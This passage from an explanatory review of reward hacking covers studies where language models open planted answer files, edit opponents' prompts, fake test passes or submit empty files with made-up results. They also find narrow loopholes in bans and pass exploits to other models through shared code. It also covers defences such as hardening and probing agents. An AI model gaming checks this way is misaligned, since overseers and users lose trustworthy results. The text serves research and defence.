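The samples are too small to rank the models. Each rate for logical bugs is based on about 25 trajectories, so GPT-5.4's 28 percent represents 7 trajectories and GPT-5.4-mini's 40 percent represents 10. The 95 percent confidence intervals are roughly 12 to 49 percent and 21 to 61 percent. For the hidden solution, a rate of zero in about 55 trajectories is compatible with a true rate of up to 6 percent. These intervals also assume that the trajectories are independent, but they come from only five bugs, some much easier to find than others, so a different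 choice of bugs could change every model's rate.

### Harder games

Roth and colleagues varied the difficulty of three puzzles for five of the models. They cut the number of guesses allowed in Wordle from six to two, raised the number of disks in the Tower of Hanoi from three to seven, and shuffled a sliding-tile puzzle more thoroughly. The hack rate rose with difficulty for most models and games. Each combination of model, game and difficulty had only ten trajectories, but the same trend in three puzzles is unlikely to be due to chance.

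One possible reason is that a flaw helps more when playing by the rules is harder. The shortest legal solution to the Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. With the bug, a player can move all the smaller disks one by one to the spare peg, move the largest to its destination, and then move the others on top of it, which takes 2n − 1 moves. The bug therefore saves 2 of 7 moves with three disks and 114 of 127 with seven.

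A harder puzzle may also lead the model to search its environment more. In one example, a model with only two guesses at Wordle read the game's source code before its first move, noticed the bug with short words and called it a cheat mechanism. It then searched the file system, found the answer and entered it. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because a model that searches more will open more files whether or not it has weighed the benefit.

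Hiding the flaw better, by contrast, reduced how often models exploited it. In Wordle, the researchers placed the solution at six levels of difficulty, from a location given in the prompt to an encrypted file deep among decoys. Three models used the flaw at several levels, but less often as it became harder to reach. The other two, Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5, opened the file in every trajectory when the prompt gave its location and never otherwise. A model's hack rate therefore depends on where the flaw is hidden.

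### Explicit prohibitions

Roth and colleagues also used the same three puzzles to compare instructions that told the model to win, to win while following the rules, or to avoid hacks and unintended behaviour. All five models hacked less with each stricter instruction, but even the explicit ban did not eliminate hacking. Pressure to win made little difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini even used the flaws less when the prompt threatened punishment or replacement for losing, and the researchers cannot explain why.

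A follow-up study gives more precise figures, although its tasks are not games. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) planted a folder with the solution and the tests in each of 89 programming and command-line tasks. They ran five models on every task under five conditions, for a total of 2,225 runs. The table shows the percentage of completed runs in which the model opened the planted files.

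| Added instruction | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 44.9 | 34.5 | 30.7 | 22.7 |
| Avoid any vulnerability | 59.8 | 25.0 | 15.9 | 17.4 | 11.8 |
| Avoid any information leak | 52.3 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Do not open solutions or tests | 7.0 | 3.4 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Do not read this folder | 16.3 | 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For every model except Gemini, the general warning roughly halved the rate, and naming the forbidden files nearly eliminated it. Designers can forbid exploiting a specific flaw only if they know about it, and then they could usually fix it instead. So the general warning is the realistic case, and under it the models still opened the files in 12 to 60 percent of runs.

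Precise instructions can also leave loopholes. GLM-5.2 had already run the planted scripts when it considered the instruction not to read the folder's contents. It reasoned that the instruction forbade reading the files but might allow running them.

Telling a model not to cheat works less well when the model has to judge for itself what counts as cheating. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave seven models data-analysis tasks in which a shortcut in the data raised the visible score but failed on new data. Other language models judged 57.1 percent of runs to be reward hacking. A rule in the prompt against such shortcuts reduced the rate only from 60.2 to 54.0 percent. Most of the reduction came from GPT-5.4, and DeepSeek V4 Pro exploited the shortcuts more often with the rule than without it.

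### Repetition after a first hack

Roth and colleagues tested whether one hack leads to another by having models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with a solution file hidden in the file system. Three models used the file, and each played 20 such series. They often needed several games to find it, but once a model had opened the file, it almost always opened it again in later games, which the researchers call addictive behaviour.

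A simpler explanation is that the model already has the file's location. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of finding the file in each game and always uses it from then on. Over ten games, it would hack about 41 percent of games on average, but 100 percent of games after its first hack. The difference would come entirely from finding the file, with no change in the model's tendency to cheat. A better test would show some models where the file is without letting them use it, then compare them with models that have already used it once.

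Repetition of the exploit still matters in practice. The model was not trained between games, so the exploit persisted only because the model could see the earlier games. A reinforcement learning agent usually needs many rewarded episodes before it reliably repeats an exploit it found by chance. These models needed to find the exploit only once, though clearing their memory would make them lose it.

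### Descriptions of the opponent

In two-player games, a model might be more willing to cheat against a strong opponent, because it is less likely to win honestly. Roth and colleagues tested this in Battleship, a blind auction and a word game in which each player tries to make the other say a secret word. The opponent was always a copy of the same model, but the prompt described it as very weak, very capable or cutting-edge, or did not describe it.

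For most models, the description of the opponent changed the hack rate by less than one standard error. The rate depended mainly on the model and also varied between games. However, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, because each combination of model, game and description had only 5 to 15 trajectories. If the true hack rate is 30 percent, the standard error with 15 trajectories is about 12 percentage points. The opponents also played at the same strength whatever the prompt claimed, so the experiment tested the effect of describing an opponent, not the effect of losing to one.

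### Whether a planted file is a fair test

The main objection to these experiments is that the prompts may not have made clear what counted as cheating. The standard Wordle prompt describes the model's access to the user's file system, lists the commands, and specifies that using them does not use up a turn. It does not forbid reading other files. A person given those instructions could reasonably take them as an invitation to look through the files.

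The two-player prompt encourages exploration even more, because it mentions that the file system contains summaries of previous matches. The researchers hid the opponent's instructions in the same part of the file system, so a model looking for the summaries has a legitimate reason to be there. The wrapper counts opening the instructions file as a hack even if the model doesn't use its contents.

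Roth and colleagues left the limits vague on purpose, because people who use such agents rarely list every forbidden action. They also cite the models' written reasoning. For instance, OpenAI's o3 wrote while playing the Tower of Hanoi that it could cheat by ignoring the rules. But the researchers selected these passages, and they concede that they cannot always tell a deliberate hack from curiosity.

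Roth and colleagues describe the note in the terminal tasks' planted folder as a sign that agents should not explore it, but the text they print only explains what the folder contains. After one run without any added instruction, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the test file and offered to redo the task without it. It had used information the designers did not want it to use, but by telling the user, it let them decide whether that mattered.

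The conditions with an explicit prohibition are therefore better evidence of cheating than the headline averages. Prompt editing is also hard to explain as curiosity, because the model has to write something for its opponent to see. Most models never edited prompts. The averages for the other flaws are still useful, but they mainly measure how models behave when nobody has told them the limits.

Tests with planted flaws also don't measure how often a model will exploit an ordinary game. Real flaws may be more numerous, or harder to find than a file containing the answer. The wrapper counts only exploits of planted flaws, so its figures are a lower bound on all hacking in the tests. Agents do exploit flaws that nobody planted. In July 2026, OpenAI agents reached another company's systems during a scored security evaluation, rather than a game, according to Semafor's *OpenAI agent hacks another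 AI startup in security test* (2026).

### A model asked to attack a multi-agent game

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026), a study of cooperation between agents, tested what language models can do rather than what they are inclined to do. The models wrote short programs to play two games, including one called Cleanup. In Cleanup, ten agents live beside an orchard and a river that slowly fills with waste. An apple is worth 1 point, but apples grow back only if the river is clean enough, and each attempt at cleaning loses the agent 1 point. Every agent benefits from a clean river but scores higher if another agent does the cleaning.

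In the main experiments, all ten agents ran the same program. The model received the program's results and wrote an improved version, three times in a row. Gallego found no evidence of reward hacking in these runs.

Separately, Gallego asked Claude Opus 4.6 to analyse the game and write policies that hacked the reward. Without further guidance, the model produced five attacks that all relied on the same fault in the wrapper. The wrapper gave each program direct access to the running game so that it could read where everything was. The program could also use this access to change the game, and nothing checked for changes before the next step. One agent ran each attack for 1,000 steps, while the other nine ran either a simple program that walked to the nearest apple or an optimised one that also cleaned the river.

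| Attack | Score against simple agents | Score against optimised agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 104 |
| Jump straight to apples | 34 | 1,000 |
| Disable the other agents | 103 | 103 |
| Remove all the waste | 765 | 765 |
| Create apples | 999 | 999 |
| Combination | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The value of an attack depended on the other players. When nobody cleaned the river, few apples grew, so jumping to apples only doubled the score. Against agents that cleaned it, the attacker collected an apple at every step. Disabling the optimised agents gained nothing, because it also stopped them from cleaning.

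Some attacks improved the measured outcome for the whole group. When the attacker created apples among the simple agents, the ten agents together earned 5.99 points per step, compared with an average of 2.75 for the best policies from the main experiments. The attacker took 999 of the group's 5,990 points over the episode. The other nine agents averaged about 555 each, far more than they could have earned beside a polluted river. The measure of how long apples remained available also rose. A researcher who looked only at these measures might conclude that the agents had learned to cooperate unusually well.

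In a zero-sum game, the victims' losses might have drawn attention to the exploit, but nobody lost in this one. Claude Opus 4.6 attacked the game because Gallego asked it to, so the result shows that the model could find such flaws but doesn't show whether a model trying to play well would use them. The main experiments turned up no exploits, but this is only weak evidence that it would not, since Gallego ran each combination of game, model and type of feedback just three times.

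### Reinforcement learning and exploit rates

Finished models have usually had some reinforcement learning before testing, which may have made them more willing to exploit flaws. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) compared two related models on tool-use tasks rather than games. The models had to process data, search logs and speed up programs, and they could take shortcuts such as reading the grader's files or inventing a result that the next step needed.

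DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and initial training on text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mostly on examples of good answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. V3 exploited the tasks in 0.6 percent of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9 percent, with a similar gap in all four groups of tasks. In one task, R1-Zero was supposed to train a statistical model. It read the program that checked submissions, found that it never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with made-up results.

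Thaman calls this an observational comparison because the two models' later training differed in more than the use of reinforcement learning. The exact rates are also doubtful. Each model attempted ten versions of each group of tasks, with six steps per version. That gives at most 60 observations per group, too few to produce the 0.4 percent rate reported for V3 in one group. The difference between the models is too large for such inaccuracies to explain, but it comes from a single pair of models.

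Other models in the same benchmark fit the pattern only partly. OpenAI's reasoning models, which had extensive reinforcement learning, exploited the tasks in 7 to 12 percent of cases, compared with 0.9 percent for the older GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never did so on the standard tasks, but did in 1 to 2 percent of cases on harder versions. If their training also included reinforcement learning, as Thaman assumes, then reinforcement learning does not always produce a high exploit rate, and other parts of the training can counteract its effect. Closing the obvious loopholes in the environment also removed most of the exploits.

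Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They used reinforcement learning to train four open models on difficult programming problems. The reward came mainly from a flawed test program that the submitted code could exploit, for example by making failed tests appear as passes. The researchers also checked each solution with a stricter program that did not affect the reward.

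All four models learned to exploit the flaws in the tests. During training, they passed the flawed tests more often, while their genuine success rate rose much less or stayed near zero. In some runs, the prompt described the exploits and forbade them. This delayed the exploits and made them less common but did not prevent them, because training still rewarded them.

Hu and colleagues either described the tricks in the prompt or first trained the models on documents about how the test software works, so the models did not discover the tricks from scratch. The experiment therefore shows that reinforcement learning can turn knowledge of a flaw into a habit of using it. A language model that has read about a game's bugs could plausibly develop the same habit if trained in that game, but this experiment used only programming problems.

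### How exploits spread between agents

In self-play, an exploit reaches the opponent at once if both sides run the same network. Hu and colleagues found that exploits can also spread between different language models through shared text. They gave other models example code from two of the models that had learned to fool the tests. The examples solved different problems from the ones the new models were given, so the new models could not copy a solution, and they received no further training.

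Given ten examples from one of these models, Claude Opus 4.7 fooled the tests in 84.9 percent of its submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 76.5 percent, Claude Opus 5 in 17.4 percent and GPT-5.5 in 0.4 percent. Most of the smaller open models hardly ever copied the trick. A low rate may mean that a model could not reproduce the exploit or that it declined to use it.

Agents most often copied the exploit when the examples contained an extra configuration file that looked like an ordinary part of the test setup. They copied a cruder exploit, which ended the test program early, much less often. Given the same number of examples, Claude Opus 4.7 copied it in only 18.6 percent of submissions.

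GPT-5.5 hardly ever copied an exploit on its first attempt at a problem. But when it failed and received the error messages, it used an exploit in up to about 30 percent of those cases, depending on whose code it had seen.

Hu and colleagues also studied chains in which each model learned from the previous one's successful submissions. Suppose a small share x of those submissions are hacks and each model sees k of them. The chance that it sees exactly one hack is about kx. If it then copies the hack with probability θ₁, and succeeds honestly with probability u₀ when it sees no hacks, the share of hacks among the next model's successful submissions is about

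x′ ≈ (kθ₁ / u₀) x

The hacks spread if kθ₁ / u₀ is greater than 1 and die out if it is less. For example, if a model sees five submissions, copies a single hack among them 10 percent of the time, and solves 25 percent of the problems honestly, the factor is 5 × 0.1 / 0.25 = 2, so the share of hacks doubles at each step while it is small. If the model solves 80 percent honestly, the factor falls to about 0.6 and the honest solutions crowd out the hacks.

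The experiments broadly matched this. The hacks generally became rarer along the chain on the full set of problems, but on problems the models found hard, they persisted in some chains long after the original source had dropped out. In one chain of Gemini 3.1 Pro models, the hacks became more common, and code comments presenting them as legitimate became both more common and more persuasive.

Exploits can spread between models without shared code. When a model that had learned to fool the tests wrote plain-language plans for other models to carry out, some of them implemented the trick. Llama 3.3 70B did so on 40.9 percent of problems when the planner could revise its advice after each attempt, and on none with an ordinary planner. Language-model players that share notes or scripts in a game could pass on exploits this way, although no known study has tested this.

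## Finding and repairing exploits

Game studios employ people to look for the kinds of flaws that learning agents find by accident. Human testers are slow and may have to start again when the code changes, so several research groups have trained agents to do part of the testing. These agents succeed when they find a flaw, such as a wall they can walk through.

After an agent reaches a flaw, a rule that software testers call an oracle must decide whether what happened was a bug. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* points out that developers don't have to train the exploring agent and the oracle together. Crashes are easy for an oracle to recognize, but a goal that was too easy to score looks like any other goal to a program.

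### Wuji and commercial combat games

In *Wuji* (2019), Zheng, Xie and colleagues, some of whom worked at the Chinese games company NetEase, derived four oracles (rules for detecting bugs) from 1,349 real bugs in four commercial games. *Multi-Label Perceptual Bug Detection in Video Games using Deep Learning* (2026) lists the oracles as covering crashes, stuck players, logical errors and poor game balance.

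A bug may appear only after a player completes several difficult tasks, so an agent that moves at random may never reach it. An agent trained only to win settles on one good route and stops exploring the rest of the game. Wuji therefore treats winning and exploring as separate aims, and combines reinforcement learning with an evolutionary search over many policies. Searches with two aims usually keep every policy that no other policy beats on both. Suppose one policy wins nine fights and visits 100 places, a second wins three and visits 800, and a third wins two and visits 90. Such a search would drop only the third, because the first beats it on both aims.

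In two popular commercial games, Wuji found three bugs that the developers had not known about and later confirmed. Three is a small number, but nobody had planted these bugs, so finding them is better evidence than success on a prepared test level. Comparing Wuji with other methods is harder. *A Lightweight Approach of Human-Like Playtesting* (2021) reports an unsuccessful request for the software.

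According to *AutoRPG* (2026), Wuji also needs access to the game's internal interfaces and typically runs on servers, so it cannot show how a game performs on a phone. AutoRPG runs on the phone itself and uses the same picture and touch controls as a player. A language model plans the attacks before each fight, and only a small dodging model learns by trial and error.

### Electronic Arts' exploring agents

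The publisher Electronic Arts (EA) has tried several rewards for test agents. In *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the agent that found a shortcut through a wall earned reward for moving towards a goal and lost the same amount for moving away, so it gained nothing by pacing back and forth. Another test level had five places where a player would get stuck. The researchers mapped where agents were when their time ran out, and all five places were clearly visible.

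The agents spread evenly over the level early in training and later converged on the best route, so a studio that keeps only the finished policy would lose most of the information about the rest of the level. The researchers equate their set-up with 3,000 human players, but they count each of an agent's choices three times because the game repeats it for three frames. Counting each choice once gives the equivalent of 1,000 players, which is still more than most studios could hire.

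Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents*, removed the goal and rewarded only exploration. They built a map 500 metres square with jumps, climbable walls and lifts, and trained 320 agents on it at once. An agent that reached a point received

R = 0.5 × (1 − N/500)

where N is the number of visits by all agents to within about five metres of that point. A new point earned almost 0.5, a point with 250 visits earned 0.25, and a point with 500 visits earned nothing. Each one-minute episode started from a place the agents had already reached, with rarely visited places more likely.

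The agents covered 90 percent of the map in about 24 hours, while a random policy with the same starting places reached only the easily accessible areas. The agents found a missing collision shape and several sticky surfaces that the researchers had planted. They also found flaws that nobody had planted. In one, an agent got stuck between two objects until the physics engine threw it into the sky, much as the seekers in hide-and-seek launched themselves from ramps. In another, agents climbed a sloping corner that players should have been able to get past only by taking a lift. People still had to mark the areas that should be out of bounds and look at the recorded routes.

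Ferdous, Kifetew and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity Driven Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for 3D Game Testing*, gave the same kind of reward to agents that work together. On several levels of a 3D game, these agents covered more than a single agent did, by three measures, and took less time. Coverage is only an indirect measure of testing, since an agent can visit a room without triggering the bug in it.

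### Goalie exploits in NHL 26

In EA's newest study, *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) looked for strategies that work too well by training agents to score against the computer-controlled goalie in a pre-release version of the ice hockey game NHL 26. The agents earned reward for each goal, plus shaped reward for bringing the puck closer and for taking promising shots. They could act only every fifth frame, and the software smoothed their stick movements, so that a person could copy whatever they found.

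As a baseline, the researchers ran ordinary reinforcement learning 20 times. Nine runs ended with a snapshot from the left of the goal and eleven with a backhand from the right. A studio would have had to fix both exploits before another run was likely to reveal a different one.

Their own method, RAID, trains agents one after another and gives no reward for a shot of the same type as an earlier agent's, taken from within two metres of it. Training one series of 30 agents took 48 hours on a single PC. Nineteen found a strategy that scored at least 10 percent of the time, but only three of the last eleven did. The researchers showed their first results to the game's developers and learned that six of the strategies matched exploits human testers had found in sessions lasting hours. EA had not yet fixed these exploits in the version the agents played.

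RAID rediscovered known exploits, which is a fair test of the method but does not show that it finds exploits that people miss. It cannot distinguish an exploit from a good way of scoring, so a person still has to review every strategy. The software also failed at first to record that some agents scored without shooting, because it logged a strategy only when an agent took a shot.

A goalie that is easily fooled is, strictly speaking, a weakness in an opponent, like KataGo's trouble with loops of stones, but a studio still has to fix it.

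### Four repairs and their costs

A developer who knows about an exploit can change the game's dynamics, change the reward, restrict the agent's interface, or detect the exploit when it happens and withhold the reward.

Changing the dynamics removes the flaw for human players too. Gordillo and colleagues closed the gap that launched agents into the sky and adjusted the slope of the corner they climbed. This kind of repair takes the most work, because somebody has to find the cause, and a correction can upset other parts of the game. It can also break policies trained on the old version. Fuchs and colleagues warn that even a slight change in the goalie can confuse a trained agent, so its failure after a repair does not prove that the exploit is gone. A newly trained agent may also miss the exploit by chance, so testers still need to try the old strategy by hand. The confusion caused by a change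 can also distort measurements of an exploit made by fixing the flaw and rerunning the policy.

Changing the reward often takes only one line of code, as it did for some of the StarCraft II exploits, but the flaw stays in the game and the new rule may fit the exploit badly. RAID's two-metre rule, for example, withholds reward from legitimate shots taken near an exploit and can also miss part of the exploit. One agent shot from either of two places depending on where it started, and about a third of its shots came from outside the circle, where later agents could still earn reward for shooting.

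Restricting the interface limits what the agent can do or observe. RAID's five-frame rule excludes exploits that depend on superhuman reactions, but it would also hide a flaw that a player with a modified controller could use. An instruction not to cheat is a looser restriction and works only on agents that understand language.

Detection lets the developer leave the game alone, but the detector has to be reliable. Suppose an exploit earns E, ordinary play earns H, and the software catches the exploit with probability d and sets the reward to zero. The exploit stops being worthwhile only if

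(1 − d)E < H

In a simple case, a win earns 1, a loss or a caught exploit earns 0, and an uncaught exploit always wins. An agent that wins half its games without the exploit then has no incentive to use it if the software catches more than half of its attempts. For an agent that wins only 10 percent, the software must catch more than 90 percent. Detection therefore has to work best early in training, when the agent is weak. False alarms raise the required detection rate because they lower the reward for ordinary play.

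Discarding an episode that contains an exploit also discourages exploiting less than giving it zero reward. Suppose an agent tries a task 16 times, with four legitimate successes, four exploits and eight failures. The algorithm reinforces each attempt by its reward minus the group's average. If nobody intervenes, successes and exploits both get 1 − 0.5 = +0.5. If exploits get zero reward, the average falls to 0.25, so legitimate successes get +0.75 and exploits get −0.25. If the developer discards the exploits, the algorithm learns nothing from them. Any exploits the detector misses still count as successes, so the agent can keep exploiting more often.

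### Constraints that remove valid solutions

The walking robot that Batra and colleagues trained, which appears in Dharna and colleagues' collection, shows another drawback. After the researchers removed the rule that restarted the simulation whenever its torso sank too low, the robot learned to travel on its hips, hardly using its feet.

The rule was a useful repair if the robot was meant to walk upright, and a designer with that goal would restore it. But if the robot only had to cover ground, the rule excluded valid solutions, including one that might help a robot with damaged feet. Training could not reveal these solutions while the rule was in force, because every attempt at them ended before the robot could move far.

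In a competitive game, such a restriction can affect the balance between players. If the hide-and-seek developers had stopped surfing by preventing agents from grabbing boxes near ramps, hiders would also have found it harder to build shelters there. A narrower change, such as applying the movement force only to agents standing on the floor, would have interfered less with shelter building. Developers can look for such side effects by training agents with and without the restriction and comparing what they learn.

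### Measured effects of hardening

The clearest figures on repair come from the tool-use tasks of the Reward Hacking Benchmark. Thaman compared an ordinary version of the environment, in which models could access grading scripts and related files, with versions that had one or more of four protections. The first removed unneeded files, and the second changed file names or embedded codes between runs. The third moved the grader outside the models' workspace and made it reject badly formed answers. The fourth checked intermediate steps by recomputing them.

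| Environment | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| No protection | 6.5% |
| Fewer accessible files | 4.1% |
| Randomised outputs | 5.2% |
| Protected grader | 3.8% |
| Checks on each step | 4.4% |
| All four | 0.8% |

With all four protections, the exploit rate fell by 88 percent, while the share of successful runs fell only from 83.2 to 82.8 percent. In one task, OpenAI's o3 was supposed to extract identifiers from a large log. Instead, it found a file of precomputed answers and copied them in two steps, while extracting them from the log took about eight. When o3 could no longer access the file, it solved the task by extracting the identifiers from the log.

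The separate reductions add up to 8.5 percentage points, more than the original rate, so the protections must block some of the same exploits. Each protection alone cut the rate by less than half, so a modest effect from one measure does not show that hardening is useless.

The exact size of the effect is uncertain. The 6.5 percent baseline is higher than the plain average of the 13 models' published rates, about 4.6 percent, perhaps because the baseline includes longer chains of tasks. The software also counts only exploits that its rules recognise, so if hardening pushed some models towards subtler exploits, the measured rate would fall further than the true one.

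### Xiaomi's probing agent

Thaman chose protections in advance, whereas the Chinese company Xiaomi used an agent to find out what needed protecting, according to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on its language models. The models trained by reinforcement learning on tasks that included repairing software. Some models earned reward by finding the published repair, for example by installing a newer release of the program and copying its code.

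Xiaomi's researchers first deleted leftover files that might contain solutions, removed later versions from each project's history and restricted network access. They then gave a "hack agent" examples of earlier exploits and let it attack the environments. The agent found many exploits that the researchers had never seen in training. They fixed these and ran the agent again, repeating the process until it could not exploit any of the environments.

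Even so, Xiaomi kept auditing the models during training and gave zero reward to any coding attempt that a grading agent confirmed as an exploit. Confirmed exploits stayed below 2 percent of attempts throughout. Each update used about 25,000 attempts, so a share just under 2 percent would be about 500 exploits per update. The figure is encouraging, but Xiaomi reports no comparable run without the probing agent, so it is unclear how much of the result is due to probing rather than the other measures.

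### What would have to hold in games

Both results come from tool-use or coding tasks, but some of the protections have counterparts in games. An authoritative server can check each move and prevent players from altering the score, and a training program can vary the map between episodes.

Physics exploits are harder to fix by restricting access. A developer can move an answer file out of reach, but an agent has to touch the floor and walls to play. The repair must then distinguish legitimate from illegitimate uses of the same object.

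Detection also needs a standard that the exploit cannot influence. Thaman's grader, for example, recomputes the right answer on hidden data. Most competitive games have no right answer to check against, so the program counts a win by surfing on a box like any other win. Developers would need separate checks, such as an alarm for any agent that moves quickly without touching the ground, but they could write these only for violations they had thought of.

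A probing agent would also have to reach the situations that the agent being trained will reach. In coding tasks, it can start from the same files. In a multiplayer game, the situations depend on the opponents. Box surfing, for example, was of little use until hiders had learned to build shelters. A probing agent that faced only beginners might judge the game safe. It would need opponents from many stages of training, including stages that the agents being trained had not yet reached.

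### Whether patching can ever finish

It seems that developers who keep finding and fixing flaws should eventually run out of them. A game is a finite program on a machine with finite memory, so it has a finite number of states and ways to go wrong. Searching for flaws takes few resources, as EA's thousand-player test set-up suggests, and searches find less over time. RAID's later agents found fewer strategies than its early ones, and Xiaomi's hack agent eventually found nothing.

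However, a finite game can have far too many states to search. A game whose state fits into only 1,000 bits (125 bytes) can have about 10³⁰¹ states. Also, RAID's dwindling results show only that one learning method was running out of one kind of strategy to find.

Patches can introduce new flaws. The patch that stopped KataGo from passing too early, for instance, created a flaw that another adversary exploited. Suppose a game has n flaws and each patch removes one but introduces b new ones on average. If b is less than 1, developers need about n/(1 − b) patches to remove them all. For 100 flaws, that is 125 patches if b is 0.2 and 1,000 if b is 0.9. If b is 1 or more, the expected number of flaws never falls. New features in commercial games also add flaws.

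A flaw that never appears in testing may still appear in a longer training run. If it is absent from 10 million test episodes, its rate is probably below three in 10 million. At that upper limit, it could still appear 120 times in 400 million training episodes, roughly the number that hide-and-seek agents needed to learn surfing. A stronger agent may also reach states that the test agent never visited. Thaman expects hardening to bring diminishing returns as models get better at finding subtle exploits, unless the environments improve too. Harder tasks already increase exploitation. With the same loopholes available, o3's exploit rate rose from 11.8 percent on standard tasks to 19.6 percent on harder ones.

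The finite-program argument therefore holds only if the game stays fixed apart from patches, those patches rarely add flaws, and the search covers everything a future agent might do. Even then, someone has to recognise each flaw as a flaw, and designers never fully specify the intended game. A more realistic target is that an agent of a given strength, trained for a given time, finds nothing that earns more reward than ordinary play. Developers have to test this again whenever the game or the agent changes, and keep watching for exploits during training, because the agent may search longer than any tester did.
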